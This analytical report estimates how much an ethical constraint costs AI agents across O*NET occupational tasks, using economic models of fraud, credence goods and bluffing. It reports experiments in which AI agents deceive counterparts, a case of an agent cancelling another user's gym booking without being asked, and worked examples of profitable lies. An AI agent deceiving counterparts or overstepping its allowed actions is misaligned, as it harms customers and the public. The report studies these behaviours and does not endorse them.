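# Classifying occupational tasks by whether deception or harm could raise AI agent performance

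## The question and the job data it rests on

This report is about classifying the tasks that make up paid work by whether an AI agent willing to deceive or cause harm would do them better than one that refuses. An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal over many steps by taking actions, such as sending messages, running programs and filling in forms, as well as by answering questions. Its principal is the person or firm it works for. A counterpart is anyone else its work affects, such as a customer, a rival, a regulator or a member of the public.

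Suppose an insurance agency uses such an agent to sell household policies, and a customer who lives near a river is considering one that excludes flood damage. If the agent doesn't mention the exclusion, the customer is more likely to buy, and may not learn of the gap until the insurer denies a claim years later. Suppose instead that a shop owner has an agent reconcile the shop's ledger with its bank statement, then checks the result line by line. Inventing an entry would gain the agent nothing, because the owner wants an accurate ledger and would find the false entry. An unscrupulous agent would probably sell more policies than an equally capable scrupulous one, but both would produce the same ledger.

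Most occupations mix both kinds of work, so two examples cannot show how much of the economy resembles the insurance sale. The proportion matters to firms choosing which agents to buy and to developers choosing which to build. A developer can hold its agents to a strict ethical standard, and its customers will hardly notice, if honesty reduces sales in only a small share of paid work. But if honesty reduces sales across a large and well-paid part of the economy, firms that insist on honest agents will keep losing business to firms that do not, and they will complain to developers.

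### Whether competition decides how agents behave

That proportion matters most to the dispute that MacAskill and Davidson (2026) set out in *The importance of AI character*. They argue that the character of AI systems will have large effects on society. They define character as the stable dispositions that shape how a system handles ethically significant situations. The term covers the whole deployed system, including the instructions a company gives the model and any filters on its outputs. They then address what they call the core counterargument, that competition will override whatever developers decide about character today.

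Companies that build AI compete on profitability, user satisfaction, public approval, and economic and military power, which may allow only a narrow range of AI characters. MacAskill and Davidson suggest that this competition might favour systems that help as much as possible, refuse nothing in certain settings such as military ones, and perhaps flatter their users. Or it might lead companies to let each buyer choose the character it likes. Human instruction narrows the range further, since users who want an unethical result can ignore an AI's objections, split a task into pieces, rewrite the system's standing instructions or retrain the model. Character can also make little difference when a task has an objectively correct output that somebody can verify, as with the shop ledger, because the agent can only supply that output or fail to supply it.

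MacAskill and Davidson agree that all this narrows the range considerably, but not to a single point. They note that companies with very different cultures succeed side by side, and that Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok already differ in meaningful ways. Probably only a handful of developers, and possibly just one, will lead once AI is much more powerful, and a lone leader would face none of the usual competitive pressure. Their argument most relevant to paid work is that if AI advances fast enough, markets may not have time to eliminate choices that make "only small or moderate differences to profitability". They add that some design changes may bring large social benefits at negligible cost, especially in rare events such as constitutional crises, which markets seldom test. Public expectations of AI will also depend partly on the systems people have already encountered.

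The strength of these arguments depends on the performance loss from restraint, which is how much worse a constrained agent is expected to perform on a task than an unconstrained one. A constrained agent will not use tactics that a stated ethical standard rules out, while an unconstrained agent is equally capable but may use any tactic. Competition can push honest agents out of ordinary commerce only if this loss is large across much of the economy, and the reply about speed works only if it is small or moderate. MacAskill and Davidson offer no estimate, and there seems to be no good measurement across the range of paid work.

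A rough calculation shows why the share of affected tasks matters as much as the size of the effect in any one of them. Let p be the share of a firm's work in which restraint costs anything, and c the average proportion of performance lost there. The firm's overall shortfall D is then

D = p × c

Suppose, using invented figures, that c is 20 per cent. A firm with constrained agents then falls 1 per cent short of an unscrupulous rival if p is 5 per cent, and 10 per cent short if p is 50 per cent. Suppose also that the shortfall compounds every year because both firms reinvest what they earn. After five years, a yearly shortfall of 1 per cent leaves the constrained firm about 5 per cent smaller than its rival, which it can probably survive, while a yearly shortfall of 10 per cent leaves it about 41 per cent smaller, which it may well not survive.

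This gives the counterargument too much weight in one respect, because it treats performance on the task as profit. A customer who discovers the missing flood cover may sue, cancel or complain in public, and MacAskill and Davidson themselves list user satisfaction and public approval among the competitive forces. It also averages over markets that have little to do with each other. An overall shortfall of 1 per cent could mean a trivial loss everywhere, or no loss in bookkeeping and a ruinous one in insurance broking. A developer that sells one general model to every trade faces roughly the average loss. A company that builds a sales agent on top of that model faces the loss in its own trade, though, as MacAskill and Davidson point out, the developer of the underlying model ultimately decides how far the company can loosen the agent's character. A single percentage for the whole economy would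 therefore leave much of the argument open, and one would also need to know which tasks make up the shortfall.

### The O*NET task list

Measuring directly how much restraint lowers an agent's performance would mean running constrained and unconstrained agents side by side on thousands of tasks. Classifying the tasks without running agents is much cheaper, but it requires a list of what people do at work. An obvious choice is O*NET, the Occupational Information Network, a free public database that the US Department of Labor sponsors. Its current release, 31.0, came out in August 2026 (O*NET, *What's New?*, 2026). Researchers have also used the O*NET list to build AI usage indices, datasets that match records of actual AI use to occupational tasks, so a label given to an O*NET task can also be applied to those datasets.

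O*NET release 31.0 has 1,016 occupation titles and 18,838 task statements, an average of about 18.5 per title. Each task statement is one sentence describing a piece of work and belongs to exactly one occupation. For example, *Insurance Sales Agents* includes "Explain features, advantages, and disadvantages of various policies to promote sale of insurance plans," and *Bookkeeping, Accounting, and Auditing Clerks* includes "Reconcile records of bank transactions."

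The two imagined agents above were doing more or less these two tasks, but the statements omit the details that made the contrast clear. The insurance statement mentions disadvantages, so on one reading an agent that conceals the flood exclusion has done the task badly. But it also gives the purpose as promoting a sale, and on that reading concealment may count as doing the task well. The bookkeeping statement doesn't say whether an owner checks the result. Bookkeeping clerks also "Complete and submit tax forms and returns", where a false figure could save the principal money because the tax authority sees the form and perhaps never the books. Insurance agents spend some of their time maintaining records and calculating premiums. Because one occupation can include such different tasks, labelling whole occupations would misclassify many of them.

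O*NET also groups similar work from different occupations under broader headings. Its task statements connect through 24,087 links to 2,087 detailed work activities, which are grouped under 332 intermediate work activities. In O*NET's *DWA Reference*, each detailed activity falls under exactly one intermediate activity, and each intermediate activity under one general activity, such as "Selling or Influencing Others". Coding the detailed activities instead of the tasks would leave about a ninth as many items to read, but the broader wording can lose a task's purpose. In the insurance example, the agent had a reason to hide the exclusion because the task's purpose was to make a sale. The detailed activity closest to that task statement is "Explain financial information to customers", which doesn't mention a sale and could also describe the work of a salaried adviser with no commission at stake.

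Most task statements come with ratings of importance, relevance and frequency. O*NET's *Task Statements* uses the first two to classify tasks as core or supplemental. A task is core if at least 67 per cent of respondents consider it part of their job (its relevance) and its mean importance is at least 3.0 on a five-point scale. All other tasks are supplemental, including those that most workers consider a minor part of their job and those below 67 per cent on relevance, however important they are to the people who do them. A researcher who coded only core tasks to save effort would therefore miss specialised tasks that half the workers in an occupation do, even if deception raised performance most on those tasks.

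O*NET's *Task Categories* lists seven answers for how often a task is done, from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more", and O*NET publishes the percentage of respondents who chose each. Its *Task Ratings* file covers 911 occupations and has fields for sample sizes, confidence intervals and a warning flag on imprecise figures. The file has 165,780 rows. If each task has nine rows (seven for frequency and one each for importance and relevance), that would make 18,420 rated tasks, or about 98 per cent of the list.

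None of these scales measures hours or money. A clerk may do a task every day and finish it in five minutes. Counting task statements does not measure hours or money either, because the count depends on how finely somebody divided the job. O*NET lists 28 tasks for bookkeeping clerks and 19 for insurance sales agents, but in 2024 the United States had nearly three times as many of these clerks as agents (1,613,400 against 568,800).

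The ratings come from people who know the jobs first-hand. The Department of Labor describes a rolling survey of about 200 occupations a year, in which workers at randomly sampled workplaces fill in standard questionnaires on paper or online. O*NET turns to occupation experts when such workers are hard to find or an occupation is small or new. O*NET's *Supporting Statement B* requires an expert to have worked in the occupation for at least a year, to have five years' experience as a worker, trainer or supervisor, and to have had some experience with it in the past six months. Response rates have been falling. When O*NET applied to renew a survey clearance due to expire in November 2024, it reported that it had sampled more workplaces and relied more on experts to compensate. Occupational analysts, rather than surveyed workers or experts, update the detailed work activities.

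The task statements can also be old. Release 31.0 brought new task ratings for 205 occupations, which leaves several hundred with earlier ones. In release 30.3, three months before, the statements for insurance sales agents still dated from 2018, according to *Data sources for Insurance Sales Agents* on My Next Move, the O*NET website for job seekers. They describe people selling insurance before language models could hold a sales conversation, so they weren't written with an AI agent in mind that might talk to hundreds of customers at once and quickly learn which omissions increase sales.

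None of the three task ratings concerns dishonesty. O*NET does include Integrity, "a tendency to be honest and ethical at work", as a work style, but it describes whole occupations and appears in the profiles of both insurance sales agents and bookkeeping clerks. The entry does not show whether employers want honest staff because they could cheat customers or because they could cheat the employer. The data on working conditions separate the two occupations better. Among insurance sales agents, 99 per cent said that dealing with external customers or the public was extremely important in their job, compared with 38 per cent of bookkeeping clerks. These figures give some indication of how often a counterpart is present, but they are a poor guide to what an AI agent would gain by misleading that person.

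## What counts as a tactic that is both unethical and profitable

To decide whether an unscrupulous agent would do a task better, one has to compare the best it could do with the best a scrupulous one could do. Let A be all the tactics open to an agent on a given task, and let P be those tactics in A that a stated ethical standard permits. Let V(a) be the payoff the principal can expect from tactic a. The cost of restraint, C, puts the earlier idea of a performance loss from restraint in exact terms:

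C = (highest V(a) for any a in A) − (highest V(a) for any a in P)

Suppose an honest sales conversation about household insurance earns the agency $100 on average, and one that omits the flood exclusion earns $120 after subtracting the cost of later complaints and lawsuits. If no other tactic earns more, C is $20 per conversation. For the shop's ledger, neither agent can do better than an accurate version, so C is zero.

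C can't fall below zero, because A includes every tactic in P, so an unconstrained agent can always do what a constrained one does. But C is often slightly above zero. A receptionist can end a call sooner by falsely telling the caller that the manager is out, and most tasks that involve other people probably offer some similar small advantage. If any positive value counted, many tasks would be coded "yes" for trivial reasons. A yes/no code therefore needs a threshold, such as a loss of at least 5 per cent of what an unconstrained agent would achieve.

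Moving the threshold can greatly change the share of affected tasks while barely changing the firm's overall shortfall. Suppose that, among 100 equally valuable tasks, restraint causes no loss on 60, a 1 per cent loss on 30 and a 20 per cent loss on 10. If any loss counts, 40 per cent of tasks are affected, their average loss is 5.75 per cent and the overall shortfall is 2.3 per cent. With a 5 per cent threshold, only 10 per cent of tasks are affected, but their average loss is 20 per cent and the overall shortfall is still 2 per cent. Two researchers who agree about every task could therefore publish shares that differ by a factor of four because they used different thresholds.

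The formula also assumes an ideal agent that always finds the best tactic. A real agent can lie when the truth would have worked better. In *Trilemma*, Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi (2026) placed AI agents in a simulated company where each had to settle an employee's work assignment. Two employees, Alice and Carol, had said in private messages that they would not work with Bob, a colleague who had harassed them, but one of them had to. Nobody told the agents to deceive, but of the 135 agents running on openly available models that tried to keep their employee away from Bob, 107 gave colleagues false or misleading reasons. The deception usually gained them nothing, since most runs ended without a valid assignment because neither agent would give way. Honesty might not have worked better for Alice or Carol, though, because an agent that gave way would have left its own employee with Bob.

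The formula holds fixed what counterparts believe about the agent, but those beliefs can give a constrained agent another advantage. If buyers know that an agent selling used cars cannot lie, they may believe it when it says a car is sound and pay more for the car. An unconstrained agent can make the same true statement, but buyers have less reason to believe it. When reputation matters this much, a firm could earn more with the constrained agent, even though it has fewer tactics.

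### The chance of discovery

A dishonest tactic may bring in money today and a penalty later, so its payoff depends on how likely somebody is to find out. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, offered the standard economic treatment. Becker assumed that a person commits an offence if the expected utility, meaning the average benefit weighted by probability, exceeds what the same time and resources would yield elsewhere. If Y is the income from the offence, f the punishment expressed in money and q the probability of conviction, the expected utility is

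q × U(Y − f) + (1 − q) × U(Y)

For a firm that cares only about average profit, this reduces to Y − qf. Now let b be what a dishonest tactic gains over the best permitted one, and L the loss if somebody discovers it. The tactic pays when

b > q × L

An agent that handles refunds for an online shop could falsely tell a customer that the deadline has passed for a $20 refund she is entitled to. The lie would save the shop $20, but if she found out, the shop would lose $150 in fees, staff time, future business and the refund itself. At a 10 per cent chance of discovery, the expected loss is $15, so the lie gains the shop $5 on average. At 20 per cent, the expected loss is $30, so the lie costs the shop $10 on average. The break-even point is about 13 per cent, so a coder who slightly misjudges the chance of discovery could put the task in the wrong category.

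Becker argued that some people become criminals because their benefits and costs differ from other people's, not because their basic motivation does. This is a reason to classify tasks as well as agents, since the same unconstrained agent would cheat on refunds in a shop whose customers rarely read the terms but pay refunds promptly if the customers did read them.

One agent may also refuse a thousand customers with the same false sentence. If each customer has a separate 10 per cent chance of finding out, about 100 will, and the shop can be fairly confident of gaining about $5,000. If there is instead a 10 per cent chance that a single published transcript alerts all of them, the average gain is still $5,000, but the shop has a 90 per cent chance of gaining $20,000 and a 10 per cent chance of losing $130,000. A cautious firm might well decline that risk. In Becker's model, people who dislike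 risk respond more to the size of a punishment than to its probability, and people who like risk do the reverse. The studies of American felonies that Becker cites suggest that those offenders liked risk, but a company with a brand to protect may not.

The answer also depends on the period over which losses are counted. Suppose the shop loses only $30 of the $150 at once, and the other $120 in profit over several years because the customer shops elsewhere. A manager who judges the agent by this quarter's accounts sees a $20 saving against a possible $30 loss, so the lie appears profitable if the chance of discovery is below two thirds. A researcher who wants to predict which agents firms will buy should use the period over which firms judge them, which may be short. The full $150 is needed to predict whether firms that buy dishonest agents will survive.

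### Whose gain, and how much damage

So far, the payoff has meant the principal's gain. The customer loses the $20 that the shop keeps, so society as a whole gains nothing. Becker measures the net damage from an offence as the harm to others minus the offender's gain. He argues that fraud and theft do net damage because they use up labour and equipment as well as moving money around. If criminals compete with one another, he says, the value of those resources roughly equals what the victims lose.

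Sellers who deceive buyers may gain nothing from it. *Asymmetric Information*, an economics text, describes a hypothetical market for an insect repellent that has no effect on insects. Buyers pay for a worthless product, but competition among the sellers leaves them no surplus from the fraud. A single seller who told the truth about the same product would still lose every customer. The cost of restraint applies to that single seller's choice, so it can be high even in a trade where buyers would be better off, and sellers no worse off, if every seller were honest.

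An agent can also deceive its own principal. Suppose a manufacturer asks an agent to check 200 product records, and the agent checks 20 and reports that all 200 are correct. The agent's apparent performance rises even though its real performance falls. V(a) should therefore mean the value of the work to a principal who knows everything about it, so that faked work never counts as raising performance. Faked work could still help the developer sell the agent, because a firm comparing two agents may see only their reports. Researchers should record faked work separately from the deception of customers and rivals, because an agent can fake a report on almost any task, and counting the two together would make dishonesty appear to help on nearly all of them.

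Profitability is also easy to confuse with three other properties of a tactic: availability, propensity and severity. Availability is whether the task offers any opportunity to use the tactic. A bookkeeping agent can invent a ledger entry, so the tactic is available, but it isn't profitable because the shop owner checks the ledger. Propensity is how often a given model uses the tactic. In the experiment by Taraz and colleagues, propensity was high although the tactic seldom succeeded, so records of misbehaviour by AI agents can't by themselves show where misbehaviour is profitable. Severity is how much damage the tactic does. An agent working for a landlord might gain $50 by inventing a cleaning charge or save $50 by skipping a gas safety check. Refraining would cost the landlord the same in both cases, but skipping the check could kill someone.

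### Definitions of deception and harm

Most everyday definitions of lying depend on the speaker's state of mind. Sherwood, in *A Lie Is a Lie*, a philosophical paper on business negotiations, counts a statement as a lie only if the speaker believes it is false and intends to deceive and disadvantage someone. This definition suits a study of human negotiators, but it is hard to apply to an AI agent and harder still to apply to a one-sentence task description. It would also leave out the insurance agent that never mentions floods. Sherwood deliberately excludes misleading omissions and true statements that create a false impression, but accepts that both can sometimes do as much damage as a lie.

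Taraz and colleagues define attempted deception by behaviour. An agent attempts to deceive another if it systematically tries to make the other believe something false, where "systematically" means in pursuit of a goal rather than at random. They leave intent out of their labels because a model's written reasoning is an incomplete and sometimes unfaithful guide to how it reached its decision. They also distinguish false claims from misdirection. Alice's agent makes a false claim if it tells colleagues she is especially well suited to a task when her messages show she is unprepared for it. It misdirects them if it offers a true consideration, such as a scheduling difficulty, in place of the real reason.

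The word "attempts" still seems to imply intent, which a person coding tasks doesn't need to judge. A tactic is deceptive if it predictably leaves a counterpart believing something that the agent's own information contradicts, and if the principal's advantage depends on that belief. Random mistakes don't count, because they help the counterpart about as often as they help the principal. The flood omission counts, because the customer thinks the policy covers floods and would be less likely to buy it if she knew otherwise.

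Leaving someone ignorant is different from leaving them with a false belief. In the staffing experiment, an agent could keep asking for the other task and decline to give a reason. Its colleagues would know that it was withholding the reason. Similarly, a seller who refuses to reveal the lowest price it would accept deceives nobody. Cases where a counterpart draws a conclusion from the silence are harder to classify, and coders are likely to disagree about them.

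The harm of a tactic is how much worse off it leaves counterparts, in money, health, safety, liberty or reputation, than the agent would have left them by using the best tactic that the standard permits. Becker writes of harm to "other members of society" that grows with the level of an activity, but does not specify a baseline. The best permitted tactic is a better baseline than the agent doing nothing, because refusing a refund would then harm no one, since an idle agent would not have given the customer the $20 either. Under the definition used here, the refused customer is $20 worse off. A rival that loses a sale to a better product suffers no harm, because it would also have lost that sale to an agent using the best permitted tactic.

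Some tactics do harm without deceiving anyone. Taraz and colleagues recount a case from August 2026 in which a user asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent cancelled another member's reservation through an unsecured interface. The user had not asked for that, and the agent could not undo it. A study limited to lies or to tasks involving conversation would miss such conduct.

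Researchers can use this definition of harm to measure damage, but not to decide which tactics a standard should forbid, because they must choose the standard before they can set the baseline.

### What buyers can and cannot check

The refund example suggests looking for tasks in which discovery is unlikely, and economists have studied one large group of them. As Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter explain in *The Economics of Credence Goods* (2011), buyers know what they are getting with an ordinary good such as petrol, can inspect clothes before buying them, and learn what a wine is like by drinking it. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added goods whose quality buyers cannot judge even afterwards, which they called credence goods. In car repair, the usual example, the owner can tell that the car runs again, but not whether it needed a new engine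 or a small adjustment.

*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways for an expert to exploit this. Undertreatment is doing too little to solve the problem, overtreatment is doing more than the customer needs, and overcharging is doing the cheap job and billing for the expensive one. Which of these is profitable depends on what the customer can check. If the owner pays only when the car runs but can't see the work, a dishonest mechanic makes the small adjustment the car needs and bills for a new engine. Replacing the engine would cost the mechanic money and add nothing to the bill. But if the owner asks to see the old parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for a replacement that never happened, and may replace a good engine instead if that job is more profitable.

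A check can therefore shift cheating from one tactic to another without ending it. Someone coding a task should keep looking after finding a dishonest tactic that a check defeats, because C depends on the best remaining tactic.

There is some evidence that customers buy services they don't need because they know less than the seller. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which an average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite a survey estimating that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary. The difference in surgery rates is suggestive, but cheating may not explain all of it, because doctors may be warier of surgery than their patients are.

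Cheating is not always profitable when quality is unverifiable. In Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model, the market removes the incentive to cheat when three conditions hold. Customers must be alike. It must be so much cheaper for one expert to both diagnose and treat the problem that the customer in effect stays with that expert. And either the customer must be able to verify which treatment they received, or the law must hold the expert liable for doing too little. Experts then find it worthwhile to commit to prices that give them no reason to cheat. For example, a garage that earns the same profit on either repair gains nothing by recommending the wrong one. Warranties reduce undertreatment, and separating doctors from pharmacies removes a doctor's reason to prescribe needless drugs. A task description that mentions diagnosis or expert advice therefore suggests that C may be high, but the coder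 also needs to know how the expert earns money and what the client can verify.

The same reasoning applies when a principal can't judge the agent's own work. A small firm that asks an agent for a legal opinion is in much the same position as the car owner.

Buyers can protect themselves when they know that a seller is withholding information. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) reviews the theory of persuasion games, in which sellers choose which verifiable information to show. Suppose that furnaces come in three equally common grades, worth $900, $600 and $300 to a buyer, and that every seller can prove the grade at no cost. If no seller disclosed anything, buyers would pay the average, $600, so the seller of a $900 furnace would gain by proving its grade. Once all such sellers do so, an undisclosed furnace is worth $450 on average, and the seller of a $600 furnace gains by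 disclosing too. A seller who still shows nothing must have a $300 furnace, so buyers will pay only $300 and the seller gains nothing by withholding the grade.

Antioch's *Revisiting McCloskey and Klamer after a quarter of a century* summarises Milgrom's conclusion that sophisticated buyers treat missing key information as an attempt to dupe them, so they buy less. Rules that punish sellers for withholding information help most when buyers are novices with broadly similar needs. They work less well when buyers want many different kinds of information, because disclosing it all becomes too costly.

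This argument applies poorly to the insurance customer by the river, because she would find the agent's silence about floods suspicious only if she knew that policies often exclude them. It also assumes that sellers can withhold evidence but not forge it, and an unconstrained agent might do both. So an honesty rule will probably reduce profits more when an agent sells to inexperienced households than when it sells to professional purchasing departments, even if the task statement is identical.

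Withholding information isn't always bad for the buyer, either. An agent that tells a cyclist about bicycle theft but leaves out boats probably saves the cyclist time. *Persuasion through Selective Disclosure* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Ottaviani, 2019) models firms that use personal data to choose what to tell each customer. It shows that both sides can benefit, depending on how much firms compete, whether customers are wary, and whether firms can set personalized prices.

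### Bluffs and other hard cases

These definitions identify deceptive tactics, but some deception is common in business and many people accept it. Sherwood gives the example of Zach, who sells packaging machines to pharmaceutical firms. Nobody has enquired about the latest model, and his boss wants to sell one quickly, even at a large discount. Zach tells Abe, a regular customer, that other customers have shown considerable interest and that his boss forbids discounts. They settle on 20 per cent off. Both statements are false, and each helps Zach only if Abe gives it some weight.

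Albert Carr defended this sort of conduct in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1968. He compared bluffing in business to bluffing in poker, which "does not reflect on the morality of the bluffer" (quoted in *Albert Carr on Business Ethics*). Thomas Carson later similarly argued that negotiators agree to give up the usual assurance that what they say is true, and Fritz Allhoff that they endorse bluffing as part of the game. Sherwood objects that not everyone has consented in this way. If everyone had, making the consent explicit should change nothing substantive.

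The argument from consent is hard to reconcile with the claim that bluffing pays. If Abe expected every statement about discounts to be false, he would ignore Zach's and the price would not change. It seems that a bluff can work without convincing him, as in poker, by making him less sure. But he pays more only if the lie makes him think a larger discount is less likely than it is. A profitable bluff is therefore deceptive by the definition above, whether or not it is acceptable.

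Carr also made the factual claim that refusing such practices puts a businessperson at a serious disadvantage, according to *Albert Carr “Is Business Bluffing Ethical?”*, an outline of his argument. Sherwood thinks that lying mostly disadvantages the negotiator who lies. The studies Sherwood reviews show how readily people lie, but not whether they gain from it. In one, 96 business students playing a vehicle manufacturer knew that the part they were buying would soon be obsolete. When the supplier asked how long the contract would last, 2 per cent told the truth, 43 per cent concealed it and 55 per cent lied. Finding out whether such lies win better terms takes experiments that measure payoffs.

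The coder still has to decide whether Zach's statements are within P, which depends on the standard used. Sherwood reports that American law imposes no general duty of good faith on negotiators and that very few courts have found it fraudulent to invent outside interest. The model rules of conduct for American lawyers exempt statements about price and about what settlement a party would accept. If Zach were a lawyer, his lie about the discount would be exempt, but on a plain reading his claims about invented customers would not. A stricter honesty rule, like those some AI developers publish for their models, might let an agent decline to answer but forbid it from creating any false belief.

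Some invented prices show how much this matters. Suppose the machine lists at $100,000 and Zach would get $70,000 by telling the truth, $75,000 by lying only about his boss, and $80,000 by telling both lies. Suppose he could also forge a test certificate, which is plainly illegal, for an expected payoff of $90,000 after likely penalties.

| Standard | Best permitted tactic | Expected payoff | Cost of restraint |
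|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forge the certificate | $90,000 | $0 |
| Law, as courts usually apply it | Tell both lies | $80,000 | $10,000 |
| Lawyers' code of conduct | Lie only about the boss | $75,000 | $15,000 |
| Strict honesty rule | Tell neither lie | $70,000 | $20,000 |

A strict honesty rule should apply in addition to the law, because an agent can break the law while being honest. For example, it could tell an applicant that the firm won't hire people of her religion. When each stricter standard keeps the restrictions of the previous one and adds more, the agent has fewer permitted tactics, so the performance it loses by complying can only stay the same or rise.

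Sales exaggeration is usually easier to classify than bluffing. Vague praise such as "the friendliest service in town" leaves few customers with a definite false belief, and laws commonly tolerate it. A specific claim such as "this furnace will halve your heating bill" is deceptive under any of these standards if the agent's own data contradict it. Hard cases are likely to involve agents that learn which customers take vague praise literally and use it only on them.

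A criminal defence lawyer who knows that a client is guilty can truthfully argue that the prosecution hasn't proved its case, and everyone in court understands that this is the lawyer's role. If the lawyer also hints that somebody else committed the crime, the jury may believe something the lawyer knows is false. Professional rules generally forbid lawyers from offering evidence they know is false, but leave considerable room for suggestion, which a strict honesty rule would not. An AI agent bound by the strict rule would be a weaker advocate, and many people would see that as a reason to relax the rule in court, since a fair trial depends on someone arguing the defendant's side.

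How an undercover investigator's work is classified depends almost entirely on the choice of standard. An agent that poses as a customer to catch a seller of counterfeit medicines must deceive the seller. If the law authorises the operation, the deception is within P, and the agent loses nothing by staying within P. Under a strict honesty rule, the best permitted tactic may be to abandon the task, which would forfeit its entire value. The private and social gains align here because the public benefits when the deception succeeds.

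Debt collection raises questions of harm more than deception. A truthful letter warning that a creditor will sue may frighten the debtor and cost her money she needs for rent. But the law permits the letter, so a legal standard that measures harm against the best permitted tactic would not count it as harmful. Falsely threatening her with arrest is deceptive and, in the United States, illegal. Calling her as often as the law allows falls between the two. A rule against lying would permit those calls, but a rule against causing avoidable distress might forbid them, which would reduce the agent's revenue if frequent calls recover more money.

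The cost that matters for whether competition will push honest agents out of the market also depends on what rivals do. The strict honesty rule costs Zach's firm $20,000, half from obeying the law and half from going further than the law requires. If rivals also obey the law, the rule puts his firm only $10,000 behind them. In a trade where rivals forge certificates and seldom get caught, his firm is $20,000 behind, and it would still be $10,000 behind if the developer required only that the agent obey the law.

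## Whether deception and harm raise agent performance in experiments

Zach's figures were hypothetical, and real ones can come only from experiments. An ideal experiment would give the same task to a constrained and an unconstrained agent, let both practise for the same length of time, and compare what each earned for its principal after refunds, complaints and lost customers. Several recent experiments on selling, bidding and running a small business come close to this design. Agents misled people in all of them, but only one isolates the effect of false claims on a sale.

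### Training models to please an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for candidates and social media posts about news events. They gave the models a factual source for each message, such as an Amazon product description, a candidate's biography or a news article, and told them to stay truthful.

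For each product, a model wrote two pitches. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 customers with different biographies, who each read both pitches and chose one. El and Zou tried two ways of training the model on these choices. In rejection fine-tuning, they trained it to write more like the pitch that won the vote. In text feedback, they also trained it to predict the customers' comments on both pitches. The trained model then competed against its untrained version on 1,024 new products, and GPT-4o checked the pitches against the product descriptions for misrepresentation. The election and social media tasks worked the same way.

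In the headline results, a 6.3 per cent increase in sales accompanied a 14.0 per cent rise in deceptive marketing. In elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in vote share came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation, and on social media a 7.5 per cent gain in engagement came with 188.6 per cent more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above 50, the share of choices that a model would win against an equal opponent, so a 6.3 per cent increase in sales means that the simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch about 56 times in 100. The misconduct figures are instead relative increases, usually from a low base. GPT-4o flagged 2.28 per cent of Llama's pitches before training and 2.60 per cent afterwards, a 14.0 per cent increase, or about three more pitches in 1,024.

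Two of the three headline pairs also combine figures from different training runs. In sales, Llama's 6.3-point gain came from rejection fine-tuning, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7 per cent. The 14.0 per cent rise in misrepresentation came from text feedback, where Llama gained 5.9 points. In elections, the 4.9-point gain is Llama's, but the 22.3 per cent rise in disinformation is Qwen's, from a run that gained only 2.4 points. Only the social media pair comes from a single run. The figures for each text feedback run are as follows, with flags meaning misrepresentation in sales and disinformation in the other two tasks.

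| Task | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Flagged before training | Flagged after training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | +0.52 | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Sales | Llama | +5.93 | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Elections | Qwen | +3.04 | 5.70% | 7.23% | +26.8% |
| Elections | Llama | +4.87 | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
| Social media | Qwen | +7.51 | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
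| Social media | Llama | +2.43 | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Misconduct and success don't reliably increase together. Llama's social media posts became more popular while disinformation in them fell by more than a quarter. Rejection fine-tuning raised Qwen's misrepresentation in sales from 0.91 to 1.43 per cent of pitches, but its win rate rose by less than a tenth of a point. El and Zou report a strong positive correlation between misconduct and success in eight of ten cases, but each case has at most three data points, one for the untrained model and one for each trained version.

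Even where performance and misconduct both rose, the flagged misconduct was too rare to explain most of the gain. If misleading pitches helped the trained and untrained models equally, and each additional one turned a certain loss into a certain win, Llama's additional misleading pitches, 0.32 per cent of the total, would add 0.32 points to its win rate, about a twentieth of the 5.93 points it gained. Under the same generous assumptions, additional misconduct would explain 3.13 of the 7.51 points Qwen gained on social media, or about two fifths. The rest presumably came from better writing, or from exaggeration too vague for GPT-4o to flag. El and Zou aimed the sales check at claims that might break American consumer law, so a phrase like "high-quality materials" could win customers without adding to the count.

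The increase in Llama's misleading sales pitches may not be real. El and Zou ran the check three times on each version of the model. In two runs, GPT-4o flagged 2.54 per cent of pitches both before and after training. The whole difference comes from the other run, in which the share rose from 1.76 per cent before training to 2.73 per cent after.

The evidence is firmer for a different simulated audience, which El and Zou described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. With these customers, training with text feedback raised Llama's sales performance by 7.1 points and its misrepresentation rate from 2.44 to 3.58 per cent. Every check after training found a higher rate of misrepresentation than any check before it. But disinformation in elections didn't change on average, and posts encouraging unsafe behaviour became slightly less common.

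El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches from Llama before and after text feedback, and people preferred the trained version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2 per cent). Simulated customers therefore seem a fair guide to which pitch appeals to people, but they are a poorer guide to profit. One trained model described a watch case as soft silicone, a material the product description never mentions, but nobody in the experiment received the case, so the experiment could not measure returns or bad reviews.

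El and Zou could have separated the effect of deception from that of skill by training another copy of each model on the same feedback with the misleading winners removed. If that copy had won as often as the one trained on all the feedback, honesty would not have reduced performance in their setting.

### Permission to lie in bidding contests

*Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) appears at first to contradict El and Zou, because its agents lied more when they had permission but did not win more. In each of 50 scenarios, two agents bid for a client's job. In one, a clothing brand wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. A junior developer would charge $3,500 but needs 21 days, and a senior one needs 10 days but charges $6,500. Each agent knows its own limits, but the client sees only what the agents say, so each has a reason to lie about the requirement it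 can't meet.

GPT-4o played the client and also served as an auditor, counting the false statements bidders made by checking what they said against their private profiles. The bidders ran on six models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max. Ying and colleagues told the bidders in one condition that they could misrepresent themselves if it helped them win, and in the other only to highlight their strengths.

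When each agent could send one proposal, permission raised the share of sessions containing a falsehood from 84–94 per cent, depending on the model, to 90–98 per cent. Win rates barely changed, from 2–10 per cent without permission to 0–12 per cent with it.

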